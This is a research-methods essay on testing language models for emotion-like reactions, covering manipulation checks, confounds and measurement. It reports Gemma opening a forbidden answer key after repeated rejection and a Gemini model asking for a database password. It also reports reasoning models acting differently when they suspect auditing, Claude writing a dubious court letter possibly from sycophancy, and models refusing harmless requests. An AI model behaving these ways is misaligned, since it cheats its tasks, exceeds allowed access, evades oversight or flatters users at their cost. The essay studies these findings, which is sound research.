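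Acted emotion can also be exaggerated. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to be afraid, it almost stopped gambling. A tester can still give such an instruction to an extra group of instances for comparison. If a distressing narrative and a plain instruction to act distressed produce the same shifts on every task, the narrative may have worked as a cue to play a role.

Huang and colleagues asked models to imagine a scene in EmotionBench. This method doesn't name the emotion, but it still tells the model to take someone's place. Ho and colleagues used a variant, having models write scenes before the card game. The model can still answer as the character would, so the human benchmark should come from people who also imagined the scene rather than people who lived through the event.

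### Changing the user's tone

Another approach is to keep the task fixed and change only the emotion the user expresses. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write single sentences in which a user expresses happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. The sentences could be rude but could not change any fact in the question that followed. The researchers put them before questions from six standard tests, in areas such as school mathematics, medicine and social situations, and compared the accuracy of three models with and without the extra sentence.

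Accuracy rarely changed much. It was especially stable in mathematics and medicine, and varied more on questions about social situations. On the medical questions, the researchers also tried stronger wording for each emotion, such as "I am very sad" and "I am extremely sad" instead of "I am sad", but this made only a modest difference. In the one model that received both, sentences written by four graduate students produced the same general pattern as sentences written by GPT-4o.

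These results are useful for judging the claim that emotional prompts make models more accurate. They are less useful for studying emotion-like reactions, because Zhao and colleagues measured only whether answers were correct, and a model could become more apologetic or cautious and still choose the right answer. The small effects could therefore mean that the emotional sentences induced no reaction, or that they induced one that did not affect accuracy. The comparison prompts also had no extra sentence, so even a large change might not have been due to emotion.

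The emotion in these prompts is the user's. The corresponding human experiment would have people solve problems for an angry client, which is different from making the people themselves angry.

### Rejecting the model's work

The remaining kind of induction targets the model itself. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models a task and then rejected their answers over several turns, with messages such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Some tasks were impossible, such as a puzzle that asks the model to apply three operations to a fraction in any order, where all six orders break the rules or miss the target. Other tasks were ordinary requests, or simple questions such as the capital of France. The researchers collected 4,000 responses per model at a temperature of 1, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10.

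Google's Gemma models reacted most. After seven rejections on impossible puzzles, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma-3-27B contained strong negative emotion (a score of 5 or higher). Some of its responses broke down into capital letters and crying emojis. Google's Gemini models also became self-critical, though they stayed coherent. The rate was below 1% for the Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo models. A researcher who tried the procedure only on Claude might conclude that rejection has no effect on language models, so it is worth including a model known to react, such as Gemma-3-27B, to confirm that the procedure works.

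When Soligo and colleagues replaced the rejections with messages such as "Continue" or "Okay", frustration stayed flat, at about 1.7 for puzzles and 0.2 for ordinary requests, so a long conversation on an unsolved puzzle was not enough to raise frustration. When they kept the rejections but hid the model's own earlier answers from it, average frustration on the puzzles rose only from 1.7 to 3.4. About 14% of responses scored 5 or higher by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when the model could see its answers. Much of the reaction thus depended on the model reading its own failed and increasingly upset replies. This might resemble a person growing more frustrated with each failure, but the model might also just be continuing in the style of the text it has already written.

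To find the source of the difference between families, the researchers compared models before and after post-training. They took replies in which Gemma had become frustrated, cut them off at an early, neutral point, and had Claude paraphrase them to disguise Gemma's style. Each model then continued from the same text. On the puzzles, post-trained Gemma expressed strong frustration in 6% of its continuations, compared with 2% for untuned Gemma and 0% for post-trained Qwen and OLMo. The three untuned models behaved broadly alike across the tests. Post-training therefore seems to have amplified the reaction in Gemma and reduced it in the other two, but the researchers could not identify which part of the training was responsible.

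Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-3-27B again in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, using twelve new scenarios in each of four settings. Each scenario had a control with the same task and number of turns. The table shows the judged frustration in the model's final reply, again on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Setting | Rejections | Treated | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
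| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.83 | 3.08 | +2.75 |
| Ordinary requests | 4 | 4.58 | 0.33 | +4.25 |
| A critic who keeps changing the requirements | 7 | 3.17 | 1.00 | +2.17 |
| A user in crisis, with no rejection | 0 | 0.58 | 0.00 | +0.58 |

The puzzles produced the highest frustration, but frustration was already 3.08 in the puzzle controls, so the difference from controls was largest for ordinary requests. Ordinary requests are therefore better for isolating the effect of rejection.

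Rejection also changed what the model did. In a separate set of scenarios, Gemma could misbehave after receiving either seven rejections or seven neutral replies. It misbehaved in 65% of cases after the rejections and 49% after the neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. Frustrated people cut corners too, but Gemma may have opened the key because it had run out of other approaches. Rejection did not worsen its performance on a different task, correcting arithmetic errors.

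Neither research team had people take part in the same conversations, so the frustration scores have no human benchmark. To test whether the reactions resemble human ones, researchers would need to give people the same puzzles and the same replies. They would also need to separate rejections of correct answers from rejections of wrong ones, because only the first kind, such as being told that Paris is not the capital of France, is unfair.

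### What a manipulation check must show

Without a manipulation check, a tester who finds no change in the warehouse estimates cannot tell whether the message induced no reaction or induced one that did not affect risk estimates. The check should show that the reaction is strong enough, distinct from other emotions, and stable.

**Strength.** The difference in effect between the induction and its neutral version should be about as large as in the human study, preferably on the same scale. The user in crisis raised Gemma's judged frustration by only 0.58 points out of 10, so if a later test in that setting found no effect of frustration, it would be weak evidence that there is none. Scores can also be too close to the maximum. The military narrative brought GPT-4 to 77.2 out of 80, so a more distressing text could hardly have raised its score.

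A test that measures only anxiety cannot distinguish it from general negativity. In Huang and colleagues' results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, for example, situations meant to cause anger lowered the model's positive score by an average of 23.6 points and raised its negative score by 2.3. Situations meant to cause anxiety lowered the positive score by 21.4 and raised the negative score by 0.3. These scores alone are too similar to distinguish the two kinds of situation.

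Checking that a text induced the intended emotion matters most for emotions with opposite effects on risk estimates, such as fear and anger, because a text that induced both might leave the average estimate unchanged. Testers should have the model rate several emotions after every induction. A fear text should raise the fear rating more than an anger text does, and the reverse should hold for the anger rating. Testers can also ask the model about certainty and control, since fear and anger differ on these appraisals.

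The reaction should be stable across runs and reworded versions of the stimulus, and it should still be present when the tester asks the main question. In the experiments by Jhaveri and colleagues, judged frustration built up over several rejections, then fell almost to zero after one neutral message. If a tester sends a friendly message before asking about the warehouse, the reaction may already be gone.

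Whether a reaction appears to have ended can also depend on the measure. The model's negative score on PANAS, the questionnaire used in EmotionBench, stayed elevated after that neutral message. The results for the puzzles depended on the measure too. The judge rated the replies as highly frustrated, but a probe for frustration, computed from the model's internal activity, did not change significantly. Testers should decide in advance which measure will count as the check, or they may be tempted to pick whichever one gives the expected result.

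The check can affect the outcome. Asking a model how anxious it is puts the word "anxious" into the context and may reveal what the test is about. Psychologists have the same problem with people, whom they must ask either before or after the main task. With a model, the tester can copy the conversation and ask the check question in one copy and the main question in the other. Jhaveri and colleagues gave the PANAS questionnaire in a separate copy this way.

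### Why some checks are circular

If a prompt says "You are furious" and the check then asks how furious the model is, a high rating cannot confirm that the induction worked. The model would give a high rating just by repeating a word from the prompt, whether or not anything else about its behaviour had changed.

Less obvious forms of the same problem are common. Coda-Forno and colleagues asked the model to describe something that makes it anxious, then gave it the anxiety questionnaire with that request still in the context. The model had therefore read the name of the intended emotion just before rating it. Similarly, if a relaxation exercise invites the reader to become calm, a model that afterwards reports being calm may only be following the text.

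A better check shares little wording with the stimulus. The tester can describe what happened without emotion words, then give the model a task that the description does not mention. To find out whether a rating merely tracks vocabulary, the tester can also give some instances of the model an unemotional text containing the same words as the stimulus, such as a dictionary entry for "furious". If the rating also rises after the dictionary entry, the rating is not a valid check.

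### Varying the dose

If a stimulus works through its emotional content, stronger versions should usually produce larger reactions. Testers can check this with several strengths, or *doses*, including a neutral one.

Researchers have varied the dose in different ways. Coda-Forno and colleagues asked for texts about something that made the model "a little", "moderately" or "very" anxious. Zhao and colleagues changed an adverb in the user's sentence. Jhaveri and colleagues varied the number of rejections from zero to seven. Changing the adverb alters almost nothing except the stated intensity, but it may be too weak to matter. Extra rejections have a stronger effect, but they also add failed attempts and make the conversation longer, so each dose needs a control with the same number of turns.

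*Gemma Needs Help* shows why testing only one number of rejections can mislead. On the puzzles, Gemma-3-27B's average frustration rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. With ordinary requests, no model scored 5 or higher until the third turn. A test with one rejection would have found almost no reaction, and a test that measured frustration only after seven rejections would not have shown when the reaction began.

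A reaction that grows with the dose isn't necessarily emotional. A model could become less confident after more rejections because it infers that its answers are worse. Comparing how the reaction grows in the model and in people gives more evidence of whether the two are alike. If people's estimates level off after two upsetting messages while the model's keep rising through ten, the reactions differ even if they match after two.

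### Adding a calming condition

A calming condition adds a soothing text after the induction to test whether the reaction shrinks. The soothing text needs a neutral counterpart of the same length, because any added text separates the distressing text from the question, which could itself weaken the reaction. Ben-Zion et al. and Wekenborg et al. both included neutral texts for this purpose, and these had much less effect than the relaxation exercises.

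The calming text should also follow a neutral stimulus in some instances, which gives four groups:

| First text | Second text |
|---|---|
| Distressing | Calming |
| Distressing | Neutral |
| Neutral | Calming |
| Neutral | Neutral |

Suppose the calming text lowers anxiety scores by 20 points after distressing news and by 18 points after neutral news. Then the text mostly makes the model report less anxiety in general, and only 2 points of the drop are due to the induced reaction.

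Calming a model can also work only partially. Soligo and colleagues added reassurance to Gemma's prompts, such as a reminder that proving a puzzle impossible also counts as success. In three-turn conversations, average frustration fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still scored 5 or higher. Training the model on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies worked much better, reducing the share of high-frustration responses across their tests from 35% to 0.3%. But when the researchers made the trained model continue an extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or higher.

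This persistence is unsurprising, because a soothing text does not remove the distressing one from the context. Only a new instance is truly unaffected.

### Choosing the mildest adequate stimulus

Nobody knows whether any language model can suffer. Soligo and colleagues argue that if distressed outputs reflect genuine internal states, reducing them could become a moral duty. Testers who take this possibility seriously have a reason to induce no more distress than the research question requires, as an ethics committee would expect in a study with human volunteers.

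Mild stimuli can make it easier to miss a real effect, but very strong stimuli also cause scientific problems. They push ratings to the top of the scale, and a model whose replies consist of capital letters and emojis cannot give a usable estimate of fire risk. They are also a poor match for most human experiments, in which ethical rules limit how much distress researchers may cause.

Some questions need a strong stimulus. Jhaveri and colleagues argue that safety tests on fresh instances may miss behaviour that appears only after repeated failure, and they recommend giving models a history of success and failure before testing them. A researcher can't learn whether an agent will cheat after seven failed attempts by testing it after one. But a short piece of bad news may be enough to test whether incidental sadness shifts risk estimates.

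The tester can begin with a small pilot at the lowest dose and increase the dose only until the manipulation check shows a clear reaction. Where the human benchmark allows a choice, a pleasant emotion or an everyday disappointment is preferable to trauma. Milder stimuli tend to produce smaller shifts, and detecting a shift half the size takes roughly four times as many runs, so more instances receive the stimulus. If models can be harmed, it is uncertain whether many mild exposures would be better than a few severe ones. The tester should therefore avoid both unnecessary runs and unnecessarily strong stimuli.

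## Separating a reaction from an opinion, a fact or a cue

An induction can change a model's answers without producing anything like an emotion. Its text may instead give the model a poor opinion of somebody, supply a relevant fact, or hint at the answer the tester wants. For example, all three explanations fit the results of a small informal test from 2026.

### Five chats about the same assault

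*Does your AI perform badly because you — you, specifically — are a bad person?*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post by the former trial lawyer Natalie Cargill, describes five new chats with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. In each one, Cargill posed as a man with an 18-month sentence for grievous bodily harm (a serious assault in English law) against his wife, and varied only his remorse. Claude's first replies differed, but all ended with an open question. Cargill then sent the same second message in every chat, asking for a letter to tell a court that he could not attend on 30 May because of a dentist's appointment.

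Cargill considers a refusal the only correct response. Such a letter would make the man look bad, and missing the hearing could get him arrested.

| What the man said about the assault | What Claude did about the letter |
|---|---|
| It was the worst mistake of his life | Declined, gave an example of an excuse that would work, and offered to talk through his options |
| He felt bad for hurting her | Declined, but offered to write to the dentist, or to the court if the treatment was urgent and he had evidence |
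| Nothing further | Declined, in a more distant tone |
| She was the one aggravating him | Wrote it, and suggested showing it to a solicitor |
| He could not say he regretted it | Wrote a brief, poor one |

In all five chats, Claude warned that the court was unlikely to accept the excuse and recommended a solicitor, but only the two least remorseful men got the letter.

Cargill compares this to a lawyer who dislikes a client and gives him what he wants just to get him out of the office. She concludes that a user's apparent character can affect how hard a model tries and how firmly it pushes back, though she does not claim that Claude disliked anyone. She ran each version once and has no results from lawyers given the same requests.

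### What else could explain the letters

Because the man blames his wife for his own violence, Claude may have formed the opinion that he is unlikely to take advice and that arguing with him would be a waste of time. A solicitor could reach the same conclusion without feeling anything. An *opinion confound* occurs when a stimulus changes what the model believes about the matter it is judging, and the tester mistakes the resulting difference in answers for an emotional effect.

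Remorse is also legally relevant. English courts can treat it as a reason for a lighter sentence, so a remorseful man may have goodwill to lose by sending a silly excuse. Cargill points out a reason for the opposite pattern too, which is that an unremorseful man needs the warning more because a court will probably take against him anyway. The messages also give no reason why the man, who has already been sentenced, must return to court, so Claude could have assumed an appeal in one chat and a formality in another.

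Another possibility, which Cargill herself raises, is *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to give users what they seem to want. The remorseful man seems open to guidance, while the unremorseful one seems to want his letter without a lecture.

Claude's first replies may also have influenced its second ones. By the time the man asked for the letter, the five contexts differed in both what he had said and what Claude had answered. Lin (2027) notes in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, that earlier replies push later ones towards consistency with them. A warm first reply could therefore make a protective second one more likely, even if the man's remorse had no further influence. In the frustration experiments with Gemma, hiding the model's earlier answers from it removed much of the reaction.

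Finally, the five openings differed in trivial ways. The man's extra words ranged in number from 0 to 16, and only the two unremorseful versions contained the word "honestly". Even details this small can change a model's answers. Lin describes research in which relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had expressed.

### The details a prompt leaves out

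The problem with the man's remorse is a general one, because changing one detail of a prompt also changes what the model infers about whatever the prompt leaves unstated.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed this with groceries. In a later version of the paper, they told GPT-4o-mini that it was a customer in a shop and varied the prices of 40 products from zero to twice the regular price. They also had the model fill in missing details. When the stated price was higher, the model gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiry date.

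A product's price and its rivals' prices may well rise together in real shops. But in an experiment meant to change only the product's price, a rise in rivals' prices spoils the comparison, because the product no longer looks expensive. The model's willingness to buy first rose with the price and then fell. Among about 1,000 Americans who answered similar questions, willingness to buy fell as the price rose.

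A human shopper's last grocery bill is fixed before the experiment starts, so the price the experimenter chooses cannot change it. But a model simulating a shopper infers the shopper's past from the prompt, so the price in the prompt can affect the past it infers. Lin calls this problem "background-reconstruction confounding".

Gui and Toubia express the ambiguity in the notation of causal inference:

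P(buy | do(price = $5)) is the probability of buying when someone sets the price at $5.

P(buy | price = $5) is the probability of buying when the price happens to be $5, along with whatever usually accompanies that price.

The same prompt can mean either, and a model trained mostly on descriptions of the world as it is may answer the second. Likewise, a tester may mean the man's lack of regret as a single changed detail, while the model treats it as evidence about what sort of man he is, whether he has done this before and whether he turns up to court.

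One remedy is to state more of the background, but this can make the responses less like those of humans. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, the simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and never if it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive to prices. Adding customer characteristics improved the predictions up to a certain number, but adding more made them worse. A tester should therefore state only the facts most likely to matter, and state them identically in every condition.

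Gui and Toubia's preferred solution is to tell the model that the price was chosen at random. This reduced the prediction error of every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%. It suits their purpose of forecasting what customers will do. In a test for an emotion-like reaction, telling the model about the random choice would reveal the manipulation, and the model might then predict how someone else would react.

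### A published dispute: GPT-4o's essays on Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran into the same difficulty with much larger numbers in *Kernels of Selfhood*. People who write an essay supporting a position they oppose often move towards that position, especially if they believe they chose to write the essay. The usual explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, a discomfort caused by acting against one's own views. A model that did the same might be showing an emotion-like reaction.

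The researchers had GPT-4o write 50 essays in favour of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. They then asked it to rate Putin on four questions, telling it that this was an unrelated task and that it should not base its answers on the essay. Its ratings were still about one standard deviation higher after a favourable essay than after a statistics essay, and about one standard deviation lower after a hostile one.

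Lehr and colleagues recognised that this could be simple carry-over, since positive text makes further positive text more likely. For their second study, with 900 runs, they either ordered the model to write a particular essay or told it that it could choose freely, though one kind would be more useful to them. These are the shifts relative to the statistics essay, in standard deviations of all the ratings:

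| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | -0.81 | -1.09 |

Offering a choice increased the shift by nearly 0.3 in both directions. Simple carry-over does not predict this increase, and differences in essay quality, as judged by another model, did not explain it.

The control essays were essential because the offer of a choice also slightly raised the ratings that followed the essay on statistics. Without subtracting those ratings, the researchers would have seen an increase of 0.40 for favourable essays and only 0.17 for hostile ones.

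Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times. The model wrote the essay in some conditions and the user supplied it in others, and the ratings followed the essay's position in every case. People feel dissonance about their own actions, so dissonance is not needed to explain the basic shift. However, Cummins and colleagues did not vary whether the model was offered a choice. They argue, correctly, that small changes of wording often have odd effects on models, but their experiments do not show that the effect of offering a choice was one of these. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answer that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and they present new data that they say invalidate the criticism.

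Even on the original figures, GPT-4o only partly resembles people. People who are ordered to write an essay usually change their views very little, whereas GPT-4o's ratings changed a great deal.

### Controls for facts, wording and first replies

A tester can rule out many of these explanations by writing better stimuli.

The first step is to give the model the same facts without emotion. The message about the mother's death might describe the phone call from the ward and the birthday present still in its wrapping. A plain version would read like a hospital record: the patient, aged 74, died this morning during a hip operation. If the record shifts the model's answers as much as the message does, the information alone is enough to explain the shift. The record should also state anything that the emotional version only implies. For example, a distraught message may suggest that the user is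 too tired to check the answer, which could make a model more careful. The comparison probably underestimates the reaction, since bad news is upsetting even when the wording is dry.

The versions should match in length, topic, spelling, punctuation and number of sentences. A tester who writes several pairs of texts instead of one is less likely to mistake the effect of an accidental difference, such as the word "honestly" appearing in only one version, for the effect of emotion.

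The tester can also use the same first reply in every chat. Developer access to a model usually lets the tester write one of its turns and insert it into the context as if the model had produced it. In the five-chat test, this could be a bland reply such as "Thank you for telling me. What do you need help with?" The contexts would then differ only in what the man had said.

Freezing the reply may remove part of a genuine reaction if the reaction builds up through the model's own words, so it is worth running the test both with and without the frozen reply. Suppose a model that writes its own first replies goes on to write the letter for the unremorseful man in 70% of runs and for the remorseful man in 20%. With the frozen reply, the figures are 35% and 25%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 10, so most of it depended on the first reply. The remaining 10 points could still come from an opinion.

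### Asking about something unrelated

If the model's estimate of the warehouse fire changes after it reads about a violent husband, its opinion of him probably didn't cause the change, because that opinion provides no information about paint and cleaning fluid.

If the husband himself asks about the warehouse, though, the model may answer less carefully or try to match his mood. It is better for someone else to share his statement, perhaps for proofreading, and then ask about the warehouse on their own behalf.

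Asking several questions that vary in how closely they relate to the stimulus is more useful than asking one. After the husband's statement, the tester could ask in separate instances about his chance of reoffending, the number of assaults in his city, the risk of arson at the warehouse and the risk of an accidental fire there. If the model is only updating its beliefs, the shift in its answers should shrink as the questions become less relevant. The shift did not shrink in this way among Johnson and Tversky's newspaper readers.

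Now suppose the model's answers change only on related questions, so that it rates hip operations as riskier after the message about the mother but gives the same estimate for the warehouse. Either a new belief about hip operations or an integral emotion, such as a fear of them, would produce this result. In people the two tend to occur together, because someone who learns that an operation can kill may also become afraid of it. This result therefore cannot separate an opinion from an integral emotion. It can count against incidental emotion, but only if a manipulation check shows that the reaction was still present when the tester asked about the warehouse.

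In the five-chat test, the letter was for the same man and concerned the same court, so even a large and reliable difference would have been ambiguous.

### Same emotion, opposite implications

To separate a reaction from an opinion, the tester can write two stimuli that should produce the same emotion but support opposite conclusions about the thing being judged.

A test could use two messages of equal length from users whose mothers have died. In the first, the mother died of a complication during a hip operation. In the second, she died of a blood clot after weeks in bed, because the hospital kept postponing her hip operation. Both messages are sad, but the first suggests that the operation is dangerous and the second that it would have saved her. The model then rates the risk of a hip operation from 1 to 7.

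Imagine that, compared with a neutral message, the rating rises by 0.6 after the death in surgery and falls by 0.2 after the death on the waiting list. Let *e* be the part of the shift that the two messages have in common and *o* the part due to opinion, which changes sign:

e + o = 0.6

e - o = -0.2

Adding the equations gives 2e = 0.4, so the common part is 0.2. Subtracting them gives 2o = 0.8, so the opinion part is 0.4. If the tester had used only the death in surgery, they might have attributed the whole 0.6 to emotion, which is three times the common part.

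This calculation assumes that both messages produce the same emotion at the same strength, which a manipulation check can test. It also assumes that the two effects simply add up and that the messages are equally persuasive in opposite directions. Equal persuasiveness is hard to guarantee. If the waiting-list story is *k* times as persuasive as the other, the second equation becomes e - ko = -0.2, and the results change:

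| k | Opinion part after the death in surgery | Common part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

At k = 1/3 the common part disappears. The plain hospital records help here because they contain the same facts with less emotion. If the two records shift the rating by similar amounts in opposite directions, k is probably close to 1.

The common part is not necessarily emotional. It includes the effect of anything that both messages contain and the neutral message lacks, so the neutral message should also mention a mother, a hospital and a hip. The calculation also doesn't show whether an emotional effect is integral or incidental, so the tester still needs the warehouse question.

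### Demand cues

A *demand cue* is anything in the prompt that indicates to the model which reaction the tester expects. Even one word may be enough. The best illustration is an experiment with 5,120 conversations, but it comes from an unreviewed post that the forum LessWrong rejected, and the post's author was the only human rater.

The experiment tested 18 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each played a data scientist at a timber company who had to finish a sales report by 5 p.m. or receive an unsatisfactory performance mark. Only the user had the figures, and he followed a fixed script in which he put the model off all day. This treatment alone barely affected the models' tone, which stayed friendly or occasionally neutral.

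In another version, the instructions also told the model to call the user Mike by default, Michael if it was upset with him and Mikey if it was pleased. The user's script was identical, but many of the models now sounded frustrated, and some threatened to involve a manager. Gemini 3.5 Flash asked for a database password in about 6.6% of its conversations, which the other models almost never did. OpenAI's newer models rarely called the user Michael.

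The bad treatment still had some effect when the instruction was present. Anthropic's models usually switched to "Michael" only late in the day, as the chance of getting the figures faded, and nearly every model switched back after the user finally provided them. The models may have been playing the part that the instruction described, or the instruction may have permitted a kind of expression that post-training normally discourages. The author acknowledges that the experiment does not show which explanation is right. Either way, a tester who had used only the version with the names would have greatly overestimated how strongly models react to being stonewalled.

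The names were also a poor measure of tone. When the author rated 150 messages with the names hidden, a third of those that had used "Michael" sounded neutral. A text classifier trained to recognise the style of messages that used the upset name matched the ratings better than the names did. All the conversations had the same workplace setting, so the results may not hold in other settings.

To measure the influence of a cue, such as an instruction with emotional content, a tester can compare four groups: a stonewalling user with and without the instruction, and a helpful user with and without it. If models given the instruction sound upset even with the helpful user, the instruction alone is enough to produce that response. A fifth group could get an equally complicated rule without emotional content, such as calling the user Michael after midday.

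Cues are hard to eliminate. Lin notes that if a prompt is too vague, a model may do a task other than the one intended, but a prompt that specifies too much measures how well the model follows instructions. The instructions for an emotion test should specify the answer format in detail and not mention feelings at all.

### Recognising the experiment

A prompt without emotional words can still be a cue if the model recognises the study. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, tested this with classic psychology experiments. One was Asch's conformity study, in which people compare the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. People went along with the group about 37% of the time.

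The model gpt-oss-120B never conformed to the group's wrong answer when the prompt described a routine task. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, it conformed in 83.3% of trials, sometimes after stating the correct length. Two Llama models conformed in close to 0% of trials whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

Bose also replaced the lines with newly invented strings of symbols. This change reduced gpt-oss-120B's conformity to 39.2% when the experiment was named. After an instruction to be agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials on the textbook version but only 3.8% on the new one. This drop suggests that the model was recalling the famous experiment.

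The name "conformity experiment" might itself work as an instruction to conform, even for a model that knew nothing about Asch. Bose suggests checking this by giving the model the name of the wrong experiment, but has not yet done this. The newly invented task was also harder for the Llama models, which complicates the comparison.

Standard emotion questionnaires and the usual answers to them are widely available online, and Lin warns that a model may reproduce learned associations with familiar items. A tester can write new questions and scenarios, collect human answers to them, and compare the results with those from the published versions. A reaction that appears only with the published version probably comes from the model's familiarity with the test.

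Models may also notice that they are being tested, even if they don't recognise a particular study. According to research that Bose cites, reasoning models refuse more requests when they appear to think someone is auditing them, and carry out harmful tasks up to twice as often when a prompt seems unreal. To check for this, the tester can copy the conversation after the main question and ask in the copy what its purpose was. If the model suspects a test more often after the distressing version than after the neutral one, that suspicion could explain the difference in its answers to the main question. This check can overestimate suspicion, because the model may only have considered the possibility of a test when the tester asked about the purpose.

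### Redesigning the five-chat test

In a better version of Cargill's test, the user would be a volunteer at a law clinic who passes on a client's statement:

"I broke my wife's arm. Afterwards I told her that [I was / she was] wrong. When my solicitor gives me advice, I [follow / ignore] it."

The choices in brackets give four statements of equal length, none of which names an emotion. The words about blame replace the five degrees of remorse, and the words about advice vary a belief that could explain why Claude argued with only some of the men.

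Another four statements begin "I checked my wife's figures" and are otherwise the same. They show whether "she was wrong" affects the model even when nobody has been hurt. The tester subtracts that effect from the effect of the same words after the assault. Each statement also has a plain record, such as "Client fractured spouse's arm. Client attributes fault to spouse. Client reports following legal advice."

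Every copy of the conversation then contains the same prewritten reply: "Thanks, I have read it. What would you like me to do?" The volunteer next asks for the letter about the dentist, in one copy for this man and in another for a different client, a tenant in a housing dispute. Both requests explain what the hearing is for, so the model does not have to guess.

The possible explanations now predict different effects of blaming the wife:

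| Explanation | Letter for the husband | Letter for the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the husband, or the legal relevance of remorse | Changes | No change |
| Accommodation to the user, who is always the volunteer | No change | No change |
| Integral emotion | Changes | No change |
| Incidental emotion | Changes | Changes |

If only the husband's letter changes, the result is still ambiguous. The statements about advice separate out the belief that he will not listen, but not a general opinion that he is a bad man, which would be the same in both. The tenant's letter is therefore more informative. If it changes too, the tester should check that the plain records have a smaller effect, and repeat the test with other offences and wordings.

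We can't tell what a human-like result would be until people have read the same statements and made the same two decisions. Someone angered by the husband might write the tenant's letter more readily, out of impatience, or might be stricter with everyone for the rest of the afternoon.

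## Measuring the reaction: ratings, wording and behaviour

After a model reads about the mother's death, a tester can collect three kinds of evidence. They can ask the model to rate how tense or sad it is, which is a *self-report*. They can score the tone of what it writes next. Or they can set a task that never mentions emotion, such as estimating the fire risk at the warehouse, and see whether its answers change.

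Ratings, wording and behaviour can each miss a reaction or suggest one that isn't there. A model that learned in post-training to deny having feelings may give the lowest rating even when its other answers have changed. A model may use a sad tone only to be polite. In a behavioural test, the reaction may not affect the chosen task, and if the answers do change, the model may only have become less careful.

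### Faults in rating scales

Some people agree with almost any statement, a habit known as *acquiescence*. Psychologists guard against it with *reversed items*, so a questionnaire that includes "I am tense" also includes "I am calm". Questionnaires given to language models need the same safeguard. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, cites earlier studies that found pervasive acquiescence in models' answers to personality questionnaires.

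If acquiescence were constant, it would cancel out in a comparison of paired instances. It causes trouble when the stimulus changes it. Suppose a model rates two statements from 1 to 4, with these averages:

| Message | "I am tense" | "I am calm" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Distressing | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Let *s* be the tension the model would report without any bias, and *b* its tendency to agree. The two answers are then:

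tense = s + b

calm = (5 - s) + b

The two ratings add up to 5 + 2b, where b is the system's tendency to agree with any statement. After the neutral message the sum is 5.0, so b is 0 and s, the reported tension, is 1.8. After the distressing message the sum is 5.8, so b is 0.4 and s is 2.4. Reported tension therefore rose by 0.6 points. A tester who had used only "I am tense" would have found a rise of 1.0, because that rating also includes the 0.4-point rise in b.

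The calculation treats "calm" as the exact opposite of "tense", but a model might report being neither, so several pairs of statements are safer than one. Tests without reversed items sometimes allow a rougher check. In EmotionBench, GPT-4's ratings of unpleasant feelings rose while its ratings of pleasant ones fell, and a greater tendency to agree with every statement could not produce both changes.

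The wording of a prompt can also affect a model's answers. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), models answered a wellbeing questionnaire, on topics such as purpose in life, through several differently worded prompts with the same meaning. Their answers were generally inconsistent across prompts, although the differences were not purely random.

The type of question can change the result. Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenarios that had four possible answers. The rankings of 25 models under the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of -0.07.

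A tester should write each question in several ways and check that the difference between paired instances appears with every wording. If the distressing message raises "I am tense" by 0.9 points and "I am on edge" by 0.8, but leaves "I feel under strain" unchanged, averaging the three ratings would hide the disagreement. The tester should also reverse the order of the options in half the runs, so that a model that tends to pick the first option will give a low rating in one half and a high rating in the other.

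Models also tend to give socially desirable answers, and more capable models do so more strongly, according to research that Contreras cites. This could hide a reaction, since calm is more desirable in an assistant than panic. It could also make the model appear to have a reaction if the distressing message made it more willing to admit to faults of any kind. To check for this, the tester can add unflattering statements unrelated to the emotion, such as "I sometimes skip steps in a calculation". If agreement with these rises as much as agreement with "I am tense", the model may have become more self-critical in general.

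Each statement should go into its own copy of the conversation, so that earlier ratings cannot influence later ones.

### Self-descriptions and behaviour in 25 models

A questionnaire can pass all these checks and still give a poor picture of what a model does. Earlier studies found that models' answers poorly matched their behaviour, but those studies used questionnaires written for people, and human personality traits may have been the wrong ones to ask about. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about the habits of AI assistants, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. Contreras derived five traits from the direct statements.

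Each of the 25 models also answered 20 ordinary prompts five times, which produced 2,500 responses. Three language models rated all the responses, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows how closely the measures agreed in ranking the models.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | -0.10 | 0.25 |
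| Guardedness | -0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

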